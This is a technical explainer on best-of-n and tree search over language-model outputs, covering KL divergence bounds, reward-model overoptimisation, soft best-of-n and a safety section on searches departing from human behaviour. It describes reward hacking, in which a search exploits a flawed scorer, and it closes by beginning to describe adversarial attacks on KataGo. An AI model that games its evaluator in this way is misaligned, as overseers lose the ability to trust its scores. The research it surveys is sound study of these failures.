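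Most language models in use have had further training, called post-training. Some of it is still imitation. For example, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) began with models trained to imitate answers people had written to sample requests. Reinforcement learning instead makes an output more probable when it earns a high score, whether or not a person would write it. After reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities no longer estimate how often people would write something, just as AlphaGo's self-play policy no longer predicted human moves.

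The reference policy for a search over outputs is the model the search starts from. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, that model is close to an imitation policy. More recent experiments often start from "instruct" models, which their developers have tuned to work as assistants. Outputs that differ only slightly from such a model's can still be very different from human writing.

### A search one step deep

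Best-of-n sampling draws n complete outputs from the reference policy, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. The scorer is usually a reward model, a network trained on pairs of outputs to predict which of the two a person would prefer. Its parts correspond to AlphaGo's:

| | AlphaGo | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | supervised network's probability for each move | reference policy's probability for each output |
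| Value estimate | value network and rollouts, averaged over many simulations | one reward-model score per output |
| Search budget | number of simulations, N | number of samples, n |
| Depth | many moves and replies | one choice among whole outputs |
| Final choice | most visited move | highest-scoring output |

Best-of-n scores each output only once and always picks the one with the highest score, so it lacks the protection against lucky results that AlphaGo gets from playing the most visited move.

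Best-of-n also uses the prior differently from the PUCT rule, which gives likely moves a bonus. In best-of-n, the prior only determines which outputs are sampled. The choice among them depends only on their scores, however common or rare their phrasing. There is no exploration constant, so n alone determines how far the result can move from the reference policy.

### The distribution and its KL divergence

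Suppose that no two outputs have the same score and that every output is so improbable that none comes up twice. Let F be the share of the reference policy's outputs that score lower than a given output. For that output to win, one of the n samples has to be that output and the other n − 1 all have to score lower. Any of the n samples could be the winning one, so

probability after selection = n × F^(n−1) × prior.

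The probability ratio is therefore n × F^(n−1). With 16 samples, an output at the 99th percentile of scores becomes 13.8 times as likely, one at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely, and the median output becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Only outputs in the top 17% become more likely.

KL(search‖prior) is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over the outputs that best-of-n returns, or

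ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln F).

For an output drawn from the reference policy, F is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so −ln F follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The winner has the highest F of the n samples and so the smallest −ln F, and the smallest of n such numbers has a mean of 1/n. The average of ln F is then −1/n, which gives

KL(search‖prior) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

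The same steps give n − 1 − ln n for the divergence in the other order.

| n | KL(search‖prior) | KL(prior‖search) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 12.2 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 58.8 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 992 | 99.9% |

The win rate is how often the selected output outscores a fresh one from the reference policy. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is at most n/(n + 1). If all n + 1 outputs have different scores, the fresh one is the best with probability 1/(n + 1), and the selected output wins otherwise. The same reward model selects the output and scores the comparison, so a win rate of 94% doesn't mean that people would prefer the selected output 94% of the time.

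The two KL columns differ widely because best-of-n almost never returns low-scoring outputs, even ones the reference policy produces often. The search-first figure grows by only about 0.7 nats each time n doubles.

The formula doesn't include the score, so the divergence measures how strongly best-of-n selects but not whether the selection improves the outputs. For example, selecting the shortest of 16 outputs gives the same divergence, 1.84 nats, as selecting the most accurate, provided there are no ties.

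### Why the formula is only an upper bound

Beirami and colleagues showed that ln n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers had treated as the exact KL divergence, can be too high. Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2^n, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and keeps growing with n.

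The error always goes in this direction because merging outcomes can't increase a KL divergence. We can arrange the outputs from worst to best along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. Drawing an output is then the same as picking a random point and taking the output whose stretch contains it, and best-of-n keeps the highest of n points. The formula is exact for the points, but each output merges all the points in its stretch, so the KL divergence for the outputs is either the same or lower.

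For long outputs the difference is usually negligible. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With 100 samples and no output likelier than one in a million, the formula gives 3.6 nats and is too high by at most 0.02. A 200-token answer in which every token had a probability of one half would be far less likely than one in a million.

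But when the group asked Gemma 9B, a Google model, for short factual answers to questions such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula clearly overestimated the divergence once they drew about 20 samples, because the model kept giving the same answer. They also plot an artificial case with five possible outputs, where the best has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The true divergence levels off early, then rises again at around 10,000 samples, when the best output starts to appear.

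### No output becomes more than n times likelier

Best-of-n can only return an output it has drawn. If the reference policy produces an output with probability p, the chance that the output appears at least once in n draws is at most n × p, so the chance that best-of-n returns it is also at most n × p.

This proof makes no assumptions about the scorer, so it holds for a perfect reward model and a badly broken one. It also doesn't require discrete outputs or untied scores. The same limit applies to any group of outputs, such as all those that contain a particular mistake. If 1 in 1,000 of the model's outputs contains that mistake, best-of-16 returns an output containing it at most 1.6% of the time.

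Tree search has no such cap, since a Go program can list every legal move and evaluate even those to which its prior gives very low probability. In the earlier PUCT example, where the search was given the moves' values, about 480 simulations made a 1-in-10,000 move 5,000 times more likely. Best-of-n with 480 samples would return an output this rare less than 5% of the time, however high its score.

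Best-of-n needs about 6,900 samples (ln 2 divided by 0.0001) to have an even chance of drawing a 1-in-10,000 output at least once. Google DeepMind gave odds of 1 in 10,000 for AlphaGo's move 37.

### Choosing by a flawed score

Suppose that 16 outputs are equally good and that the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed. Best-of-16 then picks the output with the highest error, so that output's score is too high by an average of 1.77 standard deviations. With 100 outputs, the average is 2.51 standard deviations.

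*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value. The overestimate grows with the number of bidders.

Outputs usually do differ in quality, and then selection improves quality as well as favouring lucky errors. Gao and colleagues give a formula for the case where quality and error are independent and both normal. Of the winner's lead in score over the average output, the fraction that reflects real quality is

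variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

If true quality and scoring error have equal variance, the winner's true quality is, on average, half as far above the mean as its score. With 16 samples, the winner's expected score is about 2.5 standard deviations of quality above the mean, and its expected true quality is about 1.25 above. Under these assumptions, a larger n always raises the winner's expected quality, but by less than it raises the expected score.

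True quality can fall only if the errors follow some other pattern. Suppose 1% of outputs trigger a fault in the reward model that gives them the top score, although their true quality is 3 standard deviations below average. The model scores every other output without error.

| n | Chance that the winner exploits the fault | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.03 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.87 |
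| 16 | 15% | 1.06 |
| 100 | 63% | −0.98 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | −3.00 |

A developer who checked this reward model on ordinary outputs would find it right 99% of the time, but errors on the remaining 1% have a greater effect on which output best-of-n selects as n grows.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that, in some cases, the quality that best-of-n achieves is below the best possible by at least 0.17 × √n × the reward model's typical error. The proof uses a worst case in which the language model has a probability of about 3/n of producing an output that the reward model badly overrates. That output appears among the n samples more than 95% of the time. Because it is so rare, the reward model can overrate it by a large amount without raising its average error much. A real reward model may do much better than this worst case.

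### Over-optimisation in experiments

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this effect, which they call overoptimisation. Asking people to judge enough outputs would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to give each output a "gold" score. They also used this model to label the better output in each of 100,000 pairs, held back a tenth of the pairs, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then used the smaller models to choose the best of n outputs and measured the gold scores of the chosen outputs.

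The gold score rose with n and then fell. With d for the square root of KL(search‖prior), it closely followed

gold score = d × (α − β × d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If a reward model's peak were at d = 2, for instance, the KL divergence there would be 4 nats, which corresponds to about 150 samples. The group chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples and then tested it on up to 60,000, or about 10 nats, where it still made accurate predictions.

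Larger reward models gave better results, and so did more training data, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A reference policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from best-of-n than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

This decline in quality differs from the decline in move-matching accuracy in chess, where Maia1900 kept getting stronger as its moves became less human. Output quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiment because the reward model's highest scores were wrong. The experiment did not measure how closely the outputs resembled human writing.

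A weakness of this experiment is that it used another model's score as the "true" quality. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, avoided this by using questions with known answers. They drew up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and used a public reward model to pick one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. Accuracy also rose and then fell with two other reward models.

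In one problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The correct answer, the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts, is 100 pounds. The reward model gave the highest score among 1,000 answers to a long, step-by-step solution that halved David's amount instead of Sarah's and got 50.

Yu and colleagues' remedy, called caution, lowers the scores of unusual outputs. They train a small network to reproduce some of the reward model's internal signals on typical outputs. This network makes larger errors on unusual outputs, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward model's score. The table gives peak accuracy, then accuracy at 512 samples, in percent.

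| | Reward model | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BBH-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

(MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BBH-Hard contains reasoning problems from other fields.)

Caution greatly reduces the decline, but the last column shows that the reward model contributed little. On the two harder sets, choosing the most familiar-looking output worked better than any use of the reward model. Some of the gain may also come from formatting. The wrong laundry answer didn't present its result in the required form, and caution moved it from 1st place to 996th. These results are strong evidence that a poor scorer can ruin best-of-n, but they come from one small language model and mostly from one reward model.

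How large n should be depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study this with a simple theory in which the qualities of outputs are independent normal draws. The average gain in quality, in standard deviations, can then be no more than

√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data and p is the share of outputs that are relevant to a given request.

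K limits the gain when data is plentiful. For 16 samples the bound is 1.92 standard deviations, and best-of-16 with a perfect scorer gains 1.77, which is close to the most any method could achieve with that much departure. Increasing K does not help when data is scarce. Since K is about ln n − 1, this theory gives no reason to increase n faster than in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. Data also has sharply diminishing returns, because going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

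To test the predicted dependence on data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in performance and fitted better than the alternatives they tried. However, the bound only levels off as K grows, so it doesn't explain why accuracy fell so far in Yu and colleagues' experiments.

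Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, as n grows, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once, whatever the relationship between score and quality. That can't be right in general. Suppose that outputs are good if their scores fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good output 40% of the time with one sample, 61% with three, about 5% with 50 and almost always with 10,000, so quality rises, falls and then rises again. The theorem does hold if quality changes direction only once as the score increases. A developer who can't be sure of that might stop increasing n at a peak that isn't the highest.

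### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n also draws and scores n outputs, but then picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(score/λ). When λ is close to zero, this is ordinary best-of-n. When λ is very large, every sample has the same chance, so the result is a draw from the reference policy.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that, as n grows, the output distribution approaches prior × exp(score/λ), the same exponential policy that a KL(y‖prior) penalty produces in games. If scores run from 0 to 1, the KL divergence between the two is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. With λ at 0.5 and 16 samples, this bound is 0.09 nats. With λ at 0.1, the same bound requires about 64,000 samples. At a low λ, the method must return the best output nearly every time, so that output has to appear regularly among the samples.

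The paper compares soft and ordinary best-of-n on a model with three outputs, with probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Ordinary best-of-4 scores 0.24 on average, with a KL divergence of 0.42 nats. The exponential policy with the same divergence averages 0.32. It returns the best output 34% of the time, which is 6.8 times its prior, so no way of choosing among four samples could match that rate. Soft best-of-n can come close by drawing more samples and choosing among them less greedily.

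Softening also limits how far a bad reward model can pull the results. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that, for scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from the reference policy is at most

ln( n / (1 + (n − 1) × exp(−1/λ)) ).

This limit never exceeds 1/λ, regardless of the number of samples. With λ = 0.5 and 1,000 samples, it is 1.99 nats, compared with 5.91 for ordinary best-of-n.

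Aminian and colleagues tested the method on Olmo-2 1B, a small open model, with one strong and one weak reward model, and used another language model to judge true quality. With the weak reward model, quality declined at large n, and softening reduced the decline. According to their theory, ordinary best-of-n is better when the scorer is perfect, because softening would only discard useful information.

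Khalaf and colleagues measured the benefit in an experiment with 60,000 outputs for a single request. They made the score match true quality except among the top-scoring outputs, where higher scores meant lower quality. Even when only the top 5% of outputs were misranked like this, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-n when both used about 50 or more samples.

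They also trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. They used these models to score 12,600 outputs for each of 800 requests. When ordinary best-of-n went past its peak, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ stayed at the peak. If a reward model's scores are misleading from the start, the best setting returns the reference policy.

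The same group proposes Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of samples instead of a fixed n and has only one setting. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it comes within 0.007 nats of the exponential policy with the same average score. HedgeTune, the group's method for finding the best λ or n, needs true quality scores for a sample of outputs. These might come from a reward model that takes more compute to run, but any errors it shares with the model used to pick samples will go unnoticed.

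## Step-by-step search over language-model outputs

Best-of-n sampling compares finished outputs. A search can also compare partial outputs, continuing the promising ones and dropping the rest. Searching this way involves many choices per output, as a Go program makes many moves per game, and each choice can take the text further from what the reference policy would have written.

### Searching for the most probable text

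In machine translation, the standard search looked for the translation with the highest probability under the model, without a separate value estimate. The usual method, beam search, keeps a fixed number of partial translations, such as ten. It extends each by every possible token, keeps the ten most probable results, and repeats this until the best one is complete. It can miss the most probable translation because it permanently discards partial translations outside the top ten.

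A more thorough search should give better translations if the most probable translation is the best one. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) tested this with a search that always finds the most probable translation. Adding a token can only lower a translation's probability, so the search can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the most probable complete one found so far. The test used 2,169 English sentences and a model trained on human translations into German. The table compares this search with beam search and with a greedy method that always takes the most probable next token. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

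| | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 texts | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation contained no words. Suppose, for example, that the model gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to stopping immediately and a 50% chance to each of the 20 tokens in a good translation. The good translation then has a probability of about one in a million, a thousand times lower than the empty one. Sampling would still produce an empty translation only once in 1,000 attempts, because most of the probability is spread across many acceptable translations.

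The most probable translation was empty more often for long sentences, and almost always for those above 40 tokens. With a larger model this happened less often, in 25.8% of sentences. Dividing each translation's log-probability by its length made translations about the right length, but on a subset of the sentences exact search still scored lower than ordinary beam search, 36.4 compared with 37.0.

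In open-ended writing, the most probable text tends to repeat itself. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, continue 5,000 web texts for up to 200 tokens each. They measured the continuations' perplexity under the same model (lower means more predictable) and counted how many ended in a repeating phrase.

| | Perplexity | Ended in a loop |
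|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| Greedy | 1.5 | 73.7% |
| Beam search, 16 texts | 1.5 | 28.9% |
| Sampling from the model | 22.7 | 0.2% |
| Nucleus sampling, 95% | 13.1 | 0.4% |

A perplexity of 1.5 corresponds to a typical token probability of about two-thirds, compared with about 8% for human text. Loops reinforce themselves because the model gives a phrase a higher probability each time it recurs. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that human writing keeps moving away from the most predictable word because people avoid stating the obvious.

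Plain sampling errs in the other direction. The model gives small probabilities to tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens, which together cause frequent mistakes. Nucleus sampling, which the group introduced, samples at each step from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen share, here 95%. This departure from the imitation policy brings the perplexity much closer to that of human writing, while loops stay about as rare as with plain sampling. The perplexity match is close partly because the user can adjust the share to get it.

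These models were small by later standards, but the distinction doesn't depend on size. A policy that imitates people has to make unlikely choices about as often as people do, and searching for the most probable text removes nearly all of them. Playing the most probable move did less harm in the chess tests, where each prediction was a single choice in a position from a human game. In text, each token becomes part of the context for the next, so the search is soon continuing from text no person would have written.

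### Nodes, priors and value estimates

A search for good outputs needs a value estimate as well as the model's probabilities. Each node in the tree is a request plus the text written so far, and each branch adds a token, a sentence, a reasoning step or a longer block. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the version for reasoning steps, which uses the same PUCT rule as AlphaGo, with the language model's probability for a step as the prior.

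A language model gives a prior probability for every possible next token at once. It can't list every possible sentence, so a search over sentences or steps usually samples a few candidates and chooses among them. A step's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so a long step has a much smaller prior than a short one unless the program corrects for length.

A model is asked for the final price of a $40 shirt after the price rises by 10% and then falls by 10%. The answer is $39.60, because the fall is 10% of $44. In this example, the model proposes three first steps, with these invented priors, and the search runs 20 simulations.

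| First step | Prior | Visits |
|---|---|---|
| "The changes cancel out." | 0.60 | 2 |
| "After the rise it costs $44." | 0.35 | 18 |
| "Multiply 40 by 1.1 and by 0.9." | 0.05 | 0 |

In each simulation, the model writes the rest of the solution, and the solution scores 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose solutions beginning with "cancel out" always end at $40 and the others always end at $39.60. Unvisited steps start with a value of 0, and the exploration constant is 1.

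All three scores are zero at the start, so the search first tries the most probable step, "cancel out", and gets 0. The bonus for "cancel out" is then 0.60 × √1 / 2, or 0.30, while the bonus for the $44 step is 0.35 × √1 / 1, or 0.35, so the second simulation tries the $44 step and gets 1. That step's score rises to 1 + 0.35 × √2 / 2, or 1.25, compared with 0.42 for "cancel out". The search keeps choosing the $44 step until the fifteenth simulation, when it tries "cancel out" again. The multiplication step also leads to the right answer, but the search wouldn't try it until it had run more than 400 simulations.

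The program then writes the $44 step because it has the most visits. With visit shares of 10% and 90%, KL(search‖prior) is 0.67 nats. If the model's 60% matches how often people make this mistake, the search has moved away from human behaviour by getting the answer right.

In ordinary use, the program doesn't know the correct answer, so it needs another source of scores. One option is a value network, trained on problems with known answers, that predicts from a partial solution whether the final answer will be right. Another is a process reward model, which scores each step. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a review of the field, recommends process reward models for mathematics because scoring only outcomes also rewards correct answers reached by faulty reasoning.

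Early results depended heavily on the search method. In one comparison from *Alphazero-like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (2023), a single output without search scored 0.39, and the best of 50 samples scored 2.41 after about 2,900 passes through the network. One output from a tree search called MCTS-α scored 2.22 after only 186 passes. Some other searches did worse than no search. One output from another version of MCTS scored −1.30, and breadth-first and depth-first searches scored below zero even when the program kept the best of 50 outputs.

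### How departure accumulates

Suppose a search samples n candidates for each of T steps and keeps the one with the highest value each time. A step with probability p appears among the candidates with probability at most n × p, for the same reason as in best-of-n. Multiplying over all the steps, the search can make an output up to n^T times as likely as it was under the reference policy, whereas choosing once among n whole outputs can make it at most n times as likely.

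If an output has ten steps and the reference policy gives each a 1 in 10 chance, the policy produces the whole output once in 10 billion attempts on average. If the scorer always ranks these steps highest, a search that samples 16 candidates at each step and keeps the best finds the right step 81% of the time, and produces the whole output 13% of the time. Sampling 16 whole outputs and keeping the best would return it at most 16 times in 10 billion. Both methods generate about as much text as 16 full outputs.

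KL divergence grows more slowly than the probability ratio, because it adds over steps instead of multiplying. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) extends the bound for whole outputs to

KL(search‖prior) ≤ T × (ln n − (n − 1)/n).

With 16 candidates at each of ten steps, this bound is 18.4 nats, ten times the bound for choosing once among 16 whole outputs. Best-of-n over whole outputs would need about 250 million samples to reach the same bound.

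The amount of text between choices matters because it sets the number of choices. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), blocks of 4,096 tokens worked best. A solution of 16,384 tokens then needs four choices, whereas 16-token blocks would require 1,024. *KARL* (2026) describes a system that picks the best candidate each time the model writes something, such as a search query or a summary, then repeats the process N times and combines the results. If it picks from n candidates at each of T steps and keeps the best of the N results, the maximum probability ratio becomes N × n^T.

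A search with accurate values may stay well within these limits. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies a gentler method that picks each step at random, with probability proportional to prior × value. If the goal is outputs that pass a test, and the value of a partial output is the exact chance that the reference policy will complete it successfully, the method produces passing outputs in the same proportions as they occur among the reference policy's own passing outputs. If half of the reference policy's outputs pass, no output becomes more than twice as likely, however many steps it has.

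Small errors in the values can break this guarantee. In one example, the model writes strings of the letters a, b and c at random, and a string passes if it contains no c. The value estimates are exact, except that they are slightly too high for any partial string ending in a. If the error is 10%, the method picks the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. A string of 10,000 letters then has about 5,238 a's on average, far outside the normal variation of about 50 around 5,000. Every string still passes, so the test wouldn't reveal the problem.

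Rohatgi and colleagues address this by letting the search backtrack. From a partial output, the program either adds a step, with a probability proportional to prior × value, or deletes the last one, with a probability proportional to the current value. If the program overestimates a step's value, it is more likely to add the step but also more likely to delete it afterwards, and the two effects cancel. They prove that the final outputs come as close as desired to the intended proportions, provided that the program can score finished outputs exactly and that its errors in valuing partial outputs stay within a fixed factor. Backtracking adds considerable running time, which grows with the cube of the number of steps, or with the square in a modified version.

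One experiment tested this method on Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, which had to write valid test cases for a Python function. It compared 1,000 valid outputs from each method and was repeated 20 times. The error in the distribution of output lengths was 69.8 with backtracking (standard error 8.0) and 92.2 without it (standard error 6.6), so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The types of test case did not clearly differ, and about 37% of outputs were distinct with either method.

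### Reward compared with distance

Few experiments report both how much a step-by-step search gains and how far it diverges from the original model. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) reports both for gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model already tuned as an assistant. The search generates several candidate blocks of text, estimates how helpful and how harmless the finished response will be after each one, and gives more weight to whichever quality is lagging. Responses were up to 256 tokens long. In the table, the reward is for the weaker of the two qualities, and "≤" marks an upper bound on the divergence.

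| | Reward | KL from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 candidates per 16-token block | 0.68 | ≤ 2.9 |
| 4 candidates per 16-token block | 0.95 | ≤ 9.4 |
| 16 candidates per 16-token block | 1.27 | ≤ 27.7 |
| 16 candidates per 256-token block | 0.80 | ≤ 3.0 |
| Model trained to copy the search | 1.00 | 8.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on both rewards | 0.78 | 336 |

Choosing among four candidates per short block gave a higher reward than choosing among 16 per long block and used a quarter of the generated text, but the bound on divergence was about three times as large. With two candidates per short block, the bound was close to that for 16 candidates per long block, and the reward was somewhat lower. This roughly fits Beirami and colleagues' remark that choosing block by block generally achieves a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with a tenth as many candidates.

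The bound of 3.0 looks too high. If each response fits in one 256-token block, the formula gives 1.84 nats for 16 candidates, so the published figure seems to count many responses as two blocks. Using 1.84 instead makes choosing among whole responses look even better per nat of divergence.

The last two rows are estimates from samples, not bounds. The copy keeps much of the search's reward without searching, but it is imperfect, so its divergence of 8.5 nats may differ from the search's own. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further than any of the four searches could have, but three of them achieved higher reward, so a large divergence doesn't guarantee a large improvement.

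The searches' advantage is also less clear when a different judge scores the responses. Son and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each response for helpfulness and harmlessness. They then compared the lower of its two ratings with the lower rating of a response from the original model. The search with 16 candidates per short block won 59.1% of the 1,024 comparisons, and best-of-16 over whole responses, selecting for helpfulness alone, won 58.5%. The difference between the two methods is well within the margin of error.

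Holtzman and colleagues compared model outputs with human text, but none of these value-guided experiments does. They measure departure from the reference policy, using distances from the original model or from its own successful outputs, so drift from human text is unknown.

Some methods limit the distance by design. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) describes one that multiplies the model's probability for each of its most likely tokens by exp(β × value), where β sets the influence of the value estimate. This has the same exponential form as the policy that a KL(y‖prior) penalty produces in games. The paper also describes a beam search that drops the penalty and keeps the partial texts with the highest values, so the model's probabilities affect only which candidates the search evaluates.

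### Where the comparison with Go breaks down

In Go, the rules determine both the position after each move and the winner at the end, so AlphaGo could score a finished game exactly. Adding a sentence to a text also has a known result, the longer text, but usually no rule determines how good that text is. A language-model search may therefore finish every continuation and still have only another model's estimate of how good each one is. If the text is a message to a person, the next part of the conversation also depends on the reply, which the search can only predict.

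Scores for individual steps are harder still to obtain. *SMRC* (2025) presents a system that corrects students' mathematics while keeping their own line of reasoning. Because few datasets label each step, the system works backwards from the final result and divides the change in score equally among the steps leading to it. If a partial solution scores 0.4 and the correct answer, three steps later, scores 1, each step adds 0.2, even if only one of them improved the solution. AlphaGo's value network also learned from final results, but from 30 million games with known winners.

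Some tasks are closer to Go because a search can score finished outputs exactly, by running code against tests or comparing a number with a known answer. This makes the outputs more reliable but not necessarily more human, since a correct solution passes however strangely it is written. With open-ended requests, even the final score is uncertain. When Son and colleagues chose whole responses by a harmlessness score alone, the share of comparisons won fell from 52.7% with four candidates to 51.1% with 16. They attribute the fall to over-optimisation of the reward model, although a change this small could be chance.

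There are also far more possible actions than the 250 or so in a Go position. Stahlberg and Byrne point out that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more 20-token texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. A search over sentences or reasoning steps can evaluate only the candidates it samples, so unlike a Go search, it can't choose an excellent step that the reference policy never generates.

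## When departure from human behaviour matters for safety

A developer who has tested an imitation policy thoroughly knows roughly how often it blunders or gives harmful advice. That knowledge may not hold once the developer adds a search. The safety argument against departing from human behaviour has four steps:

1. An imitation policy is acceptable because it acts roughly as people would.
2. A search shifts its choices towards whatever an evaluator scores highly.
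3. The highest-scoring choice may be something people wouldn't do.
4. Tests of the imitation policy therefore don't show that the searched policy is acceptable.

### How well each step holds up

Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper on quantilisers, agents that optimise only to a limited degree, supports starting from human behaviour. Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose summary *New paper* (2015) suggests weighting actions in the starting distribution by how likely a person is to take them. This steers the agent towards "safer and more predictable strategies".

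Imitation also copies human faults. A model that predicts what people write will repeat their lies and bad advice about as often as they do. The argument depends only on these faults being familiar ones, which occur at known rates and which other people know how to catch. This condition fails when the imitation is poor. For example, people almost never write the repeating loops that Holtzman and colleagues found in text that GPT-2 produced with greedy decoding. Familiarity is also not enough in jobs where ordinary human error is already too dangerous.

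Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, writes in his October 2017 post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* that nobody knows where to get a reward function that faithfully tracks what people care about, and that using MCTS to pursue a simple goal in the real world "wouldn't preserve alignment". (An aligned system, roughly, is one that tries to do what its users want.) When a reader asked how he knew, another replied that MCTS maximises whatever function it is given, and that optimising an imperfect function hard enough doesn't preserve alignment. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, likewise warn that training on an easily specified stand-in for a complex goal can produce misaligned behaviour.

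Go illustrates this problem poorly because the program maximises winning, which is also what its developers want. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, observes that people often see no distinction between alignment and capability in a Go program and measure its success on a single axis. AlphaGo Zero also had no human prior that its search could depart from. Christiano's example therefore illustrates how search improves a policy, but it can't show what happens when search departs from human behaviour.

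Once search is added, evidence based on the policy's likeness to people no longer applies, so the developer has to test the searched policy itself. That policy may still be better than the original. Direct tests are least useful for rare failures, which may never come up.

### Better moves, harmless habits and errors

Some departures are improvements that people had missed, such as AlphaGo's move 37. An imitation policy would hardly ever play that move, but AlphaGo harmed no one by playing it.

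Other departures are differences of style. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning regardless of the margin, so it would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. Late in game 2 against Lee Sedol, its move 167 looked like a blatant mistake to commentators because it seemed to give Lee a chance. The professional An Younggil suggested that a slack move like this was closer to a declaration of victory, and AlphaGo did win the game.

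A search may also choose an unusual action because the evaluator overrates it, and the safety argument is about these departures. Distance measures can't distinguish them from other departures. If a program always plays a move with a prior of 1%, KL(search‖prior) in that position is 4.6 nats whether the move is brilliant, harmless or losing.

AlphaGo's one loss to Lee, in game 4, shows how errors in a search can build on each other. Commentators thought Lee was losing when he played move 78, a wedge in the centre that another top professional, Gu Li, said he hadn't foreseen. AlphaGo answered badly at move 79 but still estimated its chance of winning at 70%, and that estimate didn't collapse until move 87. It then played a run of very bad moves up to move 101, fell behind, and resigned after move 180.

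David Ormerod, who covered the match for the website Go Game Guru, thought the search had neglected the critical line of play because it seemed unpromising. He wrote this before anyone had published an analysis of AlphaGo's calculations. His explanation fits the probability of 1 in 10,000 that Google DeepMind reported for Lee's move. A search with AlphaGo's published settings can need 10,000 or more simulations of a position before it first tries such an unlikely reply, and positions several moves ahead get only a fraction of the total simulations.

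If Ormerod was right, AlphaGo made its initial mistake because it stayed too close to its prior. Its search favoured the replies people usually make, and Lee played an unusual one. The bad moves that followed look more like the search exploiting errors in its evaluator. Ormerod called them typical of Monte Carlo programs. When every sound move appears to lose, such programs tend to favour moves with refutations that a strong human player would see at once, because the search has barely explored those refutations and its estimates for the moves are still too high.

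### The attacks on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such errors. They trained an opponent, called an adversary, on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player, but during its search it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

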